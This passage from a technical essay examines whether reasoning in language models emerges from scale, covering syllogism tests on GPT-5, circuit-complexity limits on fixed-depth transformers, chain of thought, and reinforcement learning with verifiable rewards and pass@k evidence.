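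Researchers tested GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano on all 256, with the terms written in four ways. They counted how often the decision was correct, and how often both the decision and the explanation were correct.

| How the terms appeared | GPT-5-nano: decision correct | GPT-5-nano: explanation correct too | GPT-5: decision correct | GPT-5: explanation correct too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 97.7% | 62.5% | 99.6% | 93.4% |
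| Double words, such as City_Socrates | 98.4% | 89.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% |
| Single letters | 97.7% | 88.3% | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| Long random strings | 96.5% | 86.7% | 100.0% | 90.2% |

(The 89.8 percent is 230 out of 256, which the paper prints as 89.4 percent.)

The stricter count matters more for structured reasoning, because a correct answer supported by an invalid argument doesn't show that the model can follow rules. With random strings, GPT-5 got every decision right but gave wrong explanations for 25 of them. Strict scores have risen quickly. In the group's earlier tests, GPT-3.5's best strict score was 46.9 percent and GPT-4o's was 82.4 percent. Newer models differ in more than scale, so the rise doesn't show that scale caused the improvement, but the scores show no sign of a ceiling.

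Dong and colleagues give two theoretical arguments for such a ceiling. One is based on the fact that a language model must divide a total probability of 100 percent among the possible next words. Given "all A are B" and "all B are C", it is valid to conclude that all A are C, and also that some A are C (assuming, as traditional logic does, that there are some As). The model can't give both continuations a probability of 100 percent, so Dong and colleagues conclude that it can't reach the symbolic level.

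Dong's argument confuses predicting the next word with judging validity. A model might give "all" and "some" half the probability each as the next word, yet still answer yes with near certainty when asked whether "all A are C" follows, and again when asked about "some A are C". It can do both because the probabilities of the possible answers add up to one separately for each question. In Dong's experiment, GPT-5 judged all 256 forms correctly when the terms were random strings, including these two. The paper also attributes the limit to self-attention, but attention divides its weights among positions in the input, not among possible next words. The argument does show that a sentence's probability is not a measure of its validity.

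A related argument about systems that learn from pictures concerns Euler Net, which takes two pictures of circles as premises. "Some W are V" is true if the circles partly overlap, if W is inside V, or if V is inside W. Each picture can show only one of these cases, so the training data can't distinguish all 24 valid forms of syllogism. This is a flaw in using a single picture to represent a sentence, but systems that read the sentences themselves don't have it.

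Dong and colleagues also argue that training a network only on premises and conclusions gives it conflicting goals. To recognize objects, it should fill in missing parts, but to reason, it must add nothing to the premises. When Euler Net received pictures that contained only green circles, it sometimes concluded that a blue circle contained a red one. After they trained it to reject such pictures, it made mistakes on half circles. They argue that training it on half circles would still leave three-quarter circles, and so on endlessly. They see the same conflict in language models, which tend to accept believable conclusions whether or not they follow from the premises.

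These failures don't prove that the conflict is unavoidable. Whether three-quarters of a circle counts as a circle is a question about perception, and even a program with perfect logic would need an answer before it could reason. Words don't have this problem, since "all" doesn't gradually turn into "some". Familiar content also affects some models far more than others. GPT-5-nano's explanations were much worse with ordinary words than with single letters, while GPT-5's were about equally good with both.

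Dong and colleagues add that learning stops once accuracy reaches 100 percent, so a model that makes correct decisions but gives faulty explanations can't improve. But language models train to lower their loss, which can keep falling after every decision is right. Minegishi's models, for example, learned analogy only after they had learned their training facts. Developers can also train a model on explanations as well as decisions. The claim holds only for a system whose sole feedback is whether its final answer was right.

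The experiments also vary scale too little to show a limit. OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, which may differ in many other ways, and two models are too few to establish a trend. Both were also trained further after pretraining, so neither shows the effect of scale alone. The paper cites one comparison within a single family, in which the small version of Google's PaLM 2 was about 75 percent accurate on syllogisms, better than the large one.

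In the Euler Net experiments, the training data grew but the network stayed the same. The network had scored 99.8 percent on its original test but 56.0 percent on randomly generated pictures. The team repeatedly added its mistakes to the training data, and accuracy peaked at 97.8 percent after 19 rounds. On syllogisms built from WordNet, a database of word meanings, the improved network scored 76 percent. It scored 100 percent on 8 of the 24 valid types and between 50 and 83 percent on the others.

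The fall from 99.8 to 56.0 percent is good evidence that a network can score almost perfectly on familiar kinds of input without having learned the rule, as with Skalse's network, which could copy only odd numbers. But a gap of 2.2 points after 20 rounds in one small network can't show that more data or a larger network would never close it.

### From artificial worlds to natural text

Experiments on artificial data can show that a network is able to learn a certain kind of inference. Saparov's small transformers learned a search procedure, so transformers don't always just memorize. Such experiments can also show what the training data must contain, such as rare parts or long searches. A failure is weaker evidence, because most of the models trained on artificial data were tiny by commercial standards, and an ability might appear only at a larger size.

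Natural text has a limited supply of well-balanced examples of each kind of inference, which could make learning harder than in these artificial worlds. But it also contains many related tasks, and its words carry information that random symbols lack, which could help a model. Wang and colleagues expect that, because of this extra information, a model of natural language would need no more parameters than their law predicts.

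Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether findings from small artificial worlds hold for natural text. The study trained 64 models with 1.3 billion to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. Earlier experiments in artificial worlds, with models of under 100 million parameters, had suggested that transformers would benefit from extra layers that mix each token with the three before it. The larger models did benefit, and at every size the worst transformer with these layers had a higher average score on 13 benchmarks than the best one without them. In earlier tests on natural text with only 100 billion tokens, the benefit had been too small to see clearly. Small artificial worlds can therefore be useful for comparing designs, but this result doesn't show that they can be used to predict how large a model must be to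 learn an ability from natural text.

Allen-Zhu also gave the models a simple test of inference. A short passage gave the birth years of three people, then matched each of three other people to someone in the first group born in the same year. The model had to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group, without first writing the name of the matching person. When a passage gave the year directly, every model repeated it correctly at least 99 percent of the time. When the answer took two steps, all the models with 1.3 billion or 3 billion parameters stayed within five percentage points of the 33 percent expected from guessing. The transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50 percent, but mixing in 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

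After training on a trillion tokens, these models could recall a stated fact almost perfectly but could barely combine two facts in a single step. The improvement at 8 billion parameters may be the start of an ability that larger models have. Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn two-step inference, but expects three-step inference to require still larger training runs. He recommends including examples of this kind of reasoning early in pretraining, which would change the content of the training data rather than the amount.

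## What a transformer of fixed depth can and cannot compute

Saparov's transformers could search only as far as their number of layers allowed. This reflects a general limit, which provides the strongest formal argument that size alone is not enough. A transformer performs a fixed number of sequential steps for each token it produces. GPT-3 uses the same 96 layers whether a question has ten premises or a thousand. Wider layers let the network do more work at once, but they don't add sequential steps. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, a long enough calculation may need more steps than the network has.

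### Threshold circuits

Computer scientists study parallel computation using circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. A circuit's size is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, so it measures how many steps must happen one after another. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1, as in a majority vote.

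TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that threshold circuits of constant depth can solve. Each input length has its own circuit, and the number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the length, but the depth must stay the same. As *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) explains, the definition also requires a single program, using very little memory, that can construct the circuit for any length. Without this requirement, the answers to hard problems could be built into the circuits' wiring.

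Circuits of this kind can add, multiply and divide numbers of any length, and can sort lists. The depth limit therefore doesn't explain why GPT-3 was poor at five-digit addition.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC0. They assumed that, on an input of n tokens, the network stores each number in c × log n bits, where c is a constant. For a million tokens and c = 1, that is about 20 bits, just enough to give every position its own label. The proof replaces each part of the network with a circuit.

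1. A function of c × log n bits has only n^c possible inputs. A circuit of depth 3 can store the answers to all of them, and its size is still a fixed power of n.
2. Attention combines information from all n positions, which involves adding n numbers. Threshold circuits can do this in some constant depth s.
3. Each layer then becomes a circuit of depth 9 + 2s, and a transformer with d layers becomes one of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d.

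For GPT-3's 96 layers, the depth is 867 + 192s, however long the prompt. The width of the layers doesn't appear in the formula. This proof works for any attention function, whereas an earlier one covered only one idealized form of attention. It depends on the assumption about precision, because the table in the first step would be too large if a single number could hold unlimited digits.

*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, states an equivalent limit in terms of logic. A single sentence built from phrases such as "for every position", "for some position" and "for most positions" can express whatever such a transformer computes. The sentence may be very long, but the same one must work for inputs of every length.

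Conversely, *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers with this precision can simulate any TC0 circuit if the input includes enough meaningless filler tokens. The filler gives the network more positions to work on in parallel but no additional sequential steps, so it stays within TC0 even with a great deal of filler.

### Keeping track of five objects

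Suppose that five objects stand in a row in the order ABCDE, and a long list of instructions rearranges them.

- Swap the first two objects. The order is now BACDE.
- Move the last object to the front. The order is now EBACD.
- Swap the first two objects. The order is now BEACD.

The task is to give the final order of the letters after following all the instructions. The result depends on the sequence of the instructions, because carrying out the second before the first gives AEBCD instead of EBACD. Threshold gates are best at counting, but counting how often each instruction occurs is not enough to determine the final order.

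A person would go through the list one line at a time, so a thousand instructions would take a thousand steps. A faster way is to merge neighbouring instructions in pairs. Any two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to a single one, and since five objects have only 120 possible orders, a table with 14,400 entries covers every pair. The first round turns 1,000 instructions into 500, the second leaves 250, and after ten rounds a single rearrangement remains. A million instructions take 20 rounds.

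NC1 is the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs and the depth grows at most logarithmically with the input length. It contains everything in TC0. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five objects is complete for NC1, which means that every other problem in the class can be translated into it. One example is working out whether a logical formula such as "(p and q) or not r" is true, given the truth of each letter. Tracking four or fewer objects requires only constant depth, because the task can be broken into a few stages of counting.

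If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth, however wide its layers are, can track five objects in a single pass through lists of every length. Any given network would get at least one list wrong beyond some length.

### Whether TC0 and NC1 differ

Complexity theorists generally believe that the two classes differ, but no proof seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) called it "a central open problem" to show that some explicit problem lies outside TC0. Researchers have not proved strong limits on what even depth-three threshold circuits can compute. The paper proves an unconditional limit on shallow networks, but only for those that output an exact real number. Proving a similar limit for networks with limited precision and yes-or-no outputs would show that some explicit problem lies outside TC0.

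AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in the autumn, but apparently not this one. The separation is not among the 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed on 7 October. ECCC (2026), an online archive for the field, listed no report announcing it between late October and 21 November.

Anthropic then released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes. He added on 3 December, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), that there are no good approaches to P versus NP. His colleague Scott Aaronson took the opposite view in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026),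 writing that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Neither discussed TC0 and NC1, but separating those two classes also requires showing that a limited kind of computation can't do something, and such proofs have recently arrived faster than experts expected.

Expert belief is also a less reliable guide than it was. Since 1999, researchers had derived many results from the exponential-time hypothesis, which sets a minimum on the time needed to solve a standard logic problem. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved it false in October. This does not directly affect TC0, but it is a good reason to keep the "if" in "if TC0 and NC1 differ".

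The broader limit doesn't depend on the five-object problem. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the input length, and it contains NC1. Even if TC0 and NC1 were the same, some problems in P could still be too hard for a single pass. The limit would disappear only if constant-depth circuits could solve everything in P, which nobody has ruled out either.

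### What written steps add

A model that writes a chain of thought reads each token back in before it produces the next. A thousand written tokens therefore take a thousand passes through the layers, and each pass can use the results of all the earlier ones. To track the five objects, the model can write down the new order after every instruction. Each pass then needs only the latest order and the next instruction, and can look up the result in a small table. With the same number of layers, the network can handle a list of any length, as long as it tracks which instruction comes next.

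*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's computational power depends on the number of steps it writes out. The table combines these results with later ones.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer of fixed depth can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
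| Proportional to n | Five-object tracking, but nothing that needs much more than n^2 time or more memory than a multiple of n |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute |

The second row comes from a lemma in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026). If a model writes only about log n tokens, the number of texts it could write is a fixed power of n. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and accept if any valid one leads to "yes", which adds only two to the depth. With an input of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of two symbols, writing ten tokens allows 1,024 texts, but writing a thousand allows about 10^301, which is too many to check this way.

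For longer chains of thought, the usual proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the tokens the transformer writes record the machine's state and the contents of its tape, and the network carries out one step at a time. A Turing machine can run any program, so a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can too.

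Some of the problems this makes solvable are plainly reasoning problems, such as deciding whether a set of rules like "if A and B, then C" leads to a contradiction. A model can write down one new conclusion at a time until it finds a contradiction or the rules yield nothing new. This problem is among the hardest in P, so a single pass can't solve it for inputs of every length unless TC0 equals P. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that a number of steps that grows as a power of the input length is probably impractical with a large transformer, since each step requires running the whole network again.

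Guhao Feng and colleagues found a similar contrast in 2023 for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. A transformer of constant size can do both if it writes out the derivation. To give the answer directly, a transformer of fixed depth would have to grow in size faster than any fixed power of the input length, assuming again that TC0 and NC1 differ. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) studied networks with fixed numerical precision, which is closer to real hardware. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), they showed that written steps let a network with a fixed number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need a proportional number of layers.

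### Layers that grow with the input

Adding layers also provides more sequential steps. A transformer could track the five objects by repeatedly merging pairs of instructions, using a few layers for each round, so the number of layers would need to grow only with the logarithm of the list's length. The search procedure that Saparov's transformers learned works in much the same way.

This task takes far fewer layers than written steps. Layers can combine a thousand instructions in ten rounds of merging, while working in writing takes a thousand written orders. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no method that writes only about log n tokens can work. Layers do more per step because each one passes on a long list of numbers at every position, while a written step passes on a single token, which carries at most 16 bits with a vocabulary of 50,000.

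Not every problem can be solved by merging pairs like this. Merrill and Sabharwal's formula converts a transformer whose number of layers grows with log n into a threshold circuit whose depth also grows with log n. Complexity theorists don't expect such circuits to solve every problem in P. For the most serial problems, twice as many dependent steps would need about twice as many layers, whereas a model that writes out its steps needs only a longer chain of thought.

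### What the limit means for real models

The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, but a real model has a maximum input length. If each round of merging took four layers, GPT-3's 96 layers would be enough for 24 rounds, or almost 17 million instructions. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so its depth need not have prevented it from tracking five objects through any list that fit in its input, even if TC0 and NC1 differ.

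The limit is tighter for inherently serial problems, in which each step depends on the one before, because 96 layers might allow only dozens of such steps. More layers would help, but developers who judge models by their loss have little reason to add them. Kaplan's 6-layer and 48-layer transformers had almost the same loss, although the 48-layer model can perform eight times as many steps in sequence.

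The theorems also concern the worst case, so a network that gets even one input wrong counts as failing to solve the problem. But a set of 10,000 if-then rules might lead to a contradiction in three steps, and a shallow network could find it by checking all the rules in parallel. Complexity theory can't establish how often people ask questions that need a long chain of dependent steps, which has to be measured.

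There is an even larger gap between what a transformer could compute with the right weights and what it learns to compute in training. Training can't help if no setting of the weights solves a problem, and it may miss a suitable setting even when one exists. For example, Allen-Zhu's smaller models could barely combine two facts, though two lookups in a row need only a few layers. That task is far below the theoretical limit, so the limit can't explain their failure.

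The positive results about chain of thought need the same caution because they prove that suitable weights exist, but not that predicting web text produces them. Training models to use a chain of thought well is a separate problem. The proofs also assume that every step is correct, but a real model makes mistakes, which compound over a long chain unless the model corrects them.

### A new architecture or more steps

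Merrill and Sabharwal traced the limit to the transformer's parallelism. During training, a transformer processes every position in a text at once, which is a large part of why it is practical to train on trillions of tokens. They speculated that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits, and that this may be an inherent weakness of scaling. If so, replacing attention with another operation would not remove the limit as long as the new network also did a fixed amount of sequential work per token.

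The theorems therefore support giving models more sequential steps, but they don't show that the transformer must be replaced. The same architecture that is confined to TC0 when run once can carry out any computation in P when run enough times. Designs that pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly can also add steps without writing them out, though experiments are needed to show whether they reason better in practice.

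For problems of unlimited length, this limit counts against the strict claim that reasoning emerges from scale alone. Pretraining a wider transformer on more text adds no sequential steps to a single pass, and a longer chain of thought adds compute at inference rather than in pretraining. The limit does not count against the idea that pretraining can teach a model to reason in steps. The text models learn to predict includes proofs, worked solutions and other written-out reasoning, and a model that has learned to continue them well could get past the single-pass limit by writing more.

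## Reinforcement learning and longer thinking as separate routes to reasoning

Pretraining can teach a model to write out steps, but it doesn't reward the model for reaching the right answer. Since 2024, developers have added a training stage that does. These systems, called reasoning models, write long chains of thought before they answer.

### How a reasoning model is made

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards starts from a pretrained model, which researchers call the base model, and repeats three steps.

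1. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes several attempts, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
2. A program gives each attempt a mark of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For programming problems, it runs the code on a set of tests.
3. The training algorithm makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable.

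*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version of the third step called GRPO. It weights each attempt by its mark minus the average mark for that problem, divided by the standard deviation of the marks. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. Because the program checks only the final answer, GRPO also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number.

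OpenAI's o1 (2024) was one of the first models trained to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the first model with downloadable weights to match o1. For a variant called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first training it on worked solutions. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took 100,000 hours of processor time, or 3.75 percent of the compute used for pretraining, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3.

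DeepSeek also produced smaller reasoning models by distillation, which means training a small model to predict a stronger model's written reasoning. This training uses no rewards.

### Why this is not scale alone

Reasoning models are not strictly a product of scale alone, because they add reinforcement learning and inference compute to pretraining. But they are still transformers, and most of R1-Zero's training compute went into pretraining. R1's success is evidence that better reasoning doesn't require a new architecture, but not that a larger pretraining run would have had the same effect.

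In an experiment by Yue and colleagues, the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 34.5 percent of MATH500, a set of competition problems, on a single attempt. After training with any of six reinforcement learning algorithms, it solved between 73.5 and 75.6 percent. The parameter count and pretraining were unchanged, so none of the improvement came from scale. Some of it may not have come from better reasoning either, because base models often give badly formatted or nonsensical answers unless the prompt includes examples, and Yue and colleagues deliberately included none.

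Size still matters among reasoning models. *Where Larger Models Excel* (Lin and Huang, 2026) compared two pairs of models on problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. Qwen3 averaged 65.8 percent with 32 billion parameters and 59.4 percent with 8 billion. OpenAI's GPT-OSS averaged 66.9 percent with 120 billion and 59.5 percent with 20 billion.

Lin and Huang attribute the difference mainly to larger models working out a problem's constraints and using them to rule out possibilities, while smaller models rely more on trial and error. This explanation is less certain than the scores because it comes from a language model that they asked to compare pairs of solutions. They told the language model which solution was correct and asked for two to five reasons why that one succeeded. The language model would probably have given reasons even if the difference between the two solutions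 had been luck.

### How reinforcement learning scales

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to find out how reasoning improves with reinforcement learning compute. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. The share of attempts that succeeded followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

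Here R0 is the starting success rate, A is the curve's ceiling, M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. In one set of runs, B was about 2, which means that a tenth of M gives about 1 percent of the possible gain and ten times M gives about 99 percent. Almost all of the improvement therefore falls within a hundredfold range of compute, whereas Kaplan's trends in loss continued over many orders of magnitude.

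Part of this contrast comes from the choice of measure. A success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so its curve must eventually flatten, while loss can keep falling until it reaches its irreducible part. The two formulas are also similar well past the midpoint, where the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks as a power law, C^(−B), just as reducible loss does in the Chinchilla formula.

The best training method in these experiments had a fitted ceiling of only 61 percent, however. The ceiling varied with the training setup, even for the same model, and with model size. Using more precise numbers for the calculations in the model's final layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent in one version of the method. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A much larger model had a higher ceiling still, and overtook the 8-billion-parameter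 model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

Within their measured range, these curves predict well. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first half of a 100,000 processor-hour run, and the second half followed it closely. But a ceiling is hard to estimate before training gets near it. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of two runs. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. By step 350, the mathematics-only run had stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on mathematics and code had levelled off. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

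*Can RL Teach Long-Horizon Reasoning to LLMs?* (2026) measured how the compute needed for reinforcement learning grows with the length of an argument, using artificial logic problems with proofs of varying depth. The compute grew as a power of proof depth, with an exponent that rose from 1.04 for simple if-then rules to 2.60 for logic that also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all". Doubling the depth therefore took about twice the compute in the easiest case and six times in the hardest. This is much slower than the exponential growth in training data that *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* reported for chaining facts without writing out steps, though the tasks and models were too different for an exact comparison.

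### Longer problems and larger models

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) measured how trained reasoning models perform as problems get longer. It tested five models distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on four tasks. The models had to add a list of numbers, check whether brackets were properly nested, decide whether a string of digits contained an even number of ones, or find the item at a given position in a list. The lists and strings had 2 to 500 items, with 100 random problems at each length.

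The probability of success fell roughly exponentially with length n, in proportion to e^(−n/v), until it reached a floor such as the score from guessing. The constant v measures how long a problem the model can handle. For addition, v rose from about 26 in the smallest model to about 364 in the largest. If we ignore the floor and assume near-perfect scores on very short lists, the smallest model would add 100 numbers correctly about 2 percent of the time and the largest about 76 percent.

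A fixed chance of making an uncorrected mistake on each number would produce this pattern. That chance would be about 4 percent for the smallest model and 0.3 percent for the largest. GPT-3's errors on longer sums had grown faster than a fixed error rate would allow, so these models seem to apply the procedure more consistently. They still don't solve long problems as reliably as short ones, because even a small error rate makes success unlikely once a problem is long enough.

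The constant v grew as parameters to the power 0.69, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.85, so doubling the model's size increased the manageable length by about 61 percent. Laber and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns and say it calls naive scaling into question. Returns per parameter do diminish, but the exponent is large by the standards of pretraining, where the parameter exponent in Kaplan's law was only 0.076.

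| What increases tenfold | What happens | Who measured the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | Reducible loss falls by about 30% | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning compute, from the midpoint (B = 2) | The share of the possible gain rises from 50% to 99% | Khatri and colleagues |
| Parameters of a distilled reasoning model | It can handle sums about 4.9 times as long | Laber and colleagues |
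| Length of the problem | A 90% chance of success falls to about 35%, ignoring the floor | Laber and colleagues |

Correct solutions got longer as the problems did, but for problems of a given length, the larger models' solutions were not clearly shorter. The compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so on a problem that both can solve, the 70-billion-parameter model uses nearly 50 times as much compute as the smallest one. A procedure with n steps may need a certain amount of writing, and developers usually reward correct answers rather than short ones. Writing more does not always help. Laber and colleagues cite several studies in which performance on mathematics and logic problems fell, or rose and then fell, as the chain of thought grew longer.

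The results come from one family of five models, which were trained to imitate R1 rather than with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek built the largest from a Llama model and the others from Qwen models, so they differ in more than size.

### What pass@k measures

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason or only makes it more often use an ability it gained in pretraining. Most of the evidence is based on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

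Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first on 20 percent of attempts and the second on 2 percent. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first on 90 percent of attempts but never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model's success rate is four times the base model's with one attempt, but the base model's is higher with ten, because training made the model find one solution reliably and stop finding another.

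Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models of several sizes, in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, another base model solved 23 at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

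When Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, they found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 problems, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. The base model also assigned high probability to the solutions its trained version wrote, though they checked this on only two competition problems. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. By contrast, a model trained to imitate R1, a method called distillation, stayed ahead of its base model at every k they tested. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

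Their results are less uniform than that conclusion suggests. On MATH500, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model even at 256 attempts, with 96.4 to 97.4 percent against 96.2. The score fell below the base model's, to 95.4 percent, only with longer training. Solving a problem once in 256 attempts is also a weak form of ability, because without a checker a user wouldn't know which answer to believe.

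### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

One reply is that the training hadn't gone on long enough or covered enough kinds of problem. ProRL (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, the model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model and rivalled larger models on some benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues also cite work by Wen and others showing that the comparison can change if researchers check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

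But longer training on the same problems can make coverage worse. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained on one set of mathematics problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. They attribute the fall to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in eight, its pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is practically 1. More training on that problem can barely improve pass@256, but it continues to concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that the losses occur on borderline problems, where training may commit the model to a wrong approach before it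 happens to sample a rare correct one.

A falling average can therefore hide new successes. Chen and colleagues followed the problems that the base model had failed on all 256 attempts, and found that some became solvable early in training, although more of the previously solvable ones were lost. When they updated the model only on problems with no correct attempt out of eight, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. (In their setup a wrong answer earns −1, so a model can learn to avoid its failed approaches even when none has worked.)

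This shows that the losses are avoidable, but not that the gains are new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77 percent chance of failing all 256 attempts, so some of the "unsolvable" problems were probably solvable, but only rarely.

The distinction between new and existing abilities may matter less for long chains of reasoning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that, because errors compound along a chain, improving existing skills can let a model solve problems it previously could not. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, no realistic number of attempts would produce a solution to a 200-step problem, but at 99 percent per step it would succeed about 13 percent of the time. Training could therefore make the problem solvable in practice without teaching the model any new kind of step.

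Cheng and colleagues found that coverage can rise or fall. They trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared it with its base model at up to 1,024 attempts. On most tests, especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But on a task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a similar consensus that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model already does well but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

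Cheng and colleagues also classified the strategies in 16 solutions from each model to each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, an average of 2.66 compared with 3.24, but 12.7 percent of its solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's solutions compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's used binary search, which is faster. Sixteen solutions are too few to show that a strategy is new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5 percent of the time would be missing from 44 percent of sets of that size. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of training, changing how often a model uses its existing strategies is enough to widen or narrow its coverage.

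Their results for other subjects are more direct evidence of whether the models learn rules that apply to any content. Training on mathematics consistently improved performance in mathematics. But on many tasks outside mathematics and programming, training Qwen and Google's Gemma on the same problems made one model better and the other worse. If the training had taught a general method of reasoning, the improvement should have carried over more evenly.

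### Latent ability in larger models

If reinforcement learning mainly draws out abilities from pretraining, much less training might do the same. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, tested this on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. Training on only 29 of R1's written solutions recovered much of the reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter model, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse. The paper also reports large gains in the 32-billion-parameter model from adjusting only 0.03 percent as many parameters as full training would, so the larger model's greater capacity for training doesn't explain its advantage.

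Twenty-nine solutions are too few to teach much mathematics. The larger model must already have had most of the ability it needed, and learned from the examples how to use it. This is some of the best evidence that scale contributes to reasoning, because a larger model can have an ability that its ordinary answers don't reveal. Testing a base model with a simple prompt may therefore underestimate what it learned in pretraining.

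Even so, the result does not isolate the effect of scale, because the "Instruct" models had been further trained to follow instructions and the examples came from a model trained with reinforcement learning. The small models' loss on held-out solutions improved while their reasoning did not, which is another case of loss being a poor guide to ability.

### How much pretraining reinforcement learning needs

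Measuring how pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it interact requires varying both, which is too expensive with large language models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess instead. They pretrained transformers of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next move in human games. They used 11 compute budgets, from 6.5 × 10^16 to 6.5 × 10^19 operations, the largest of which was about 9,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's.

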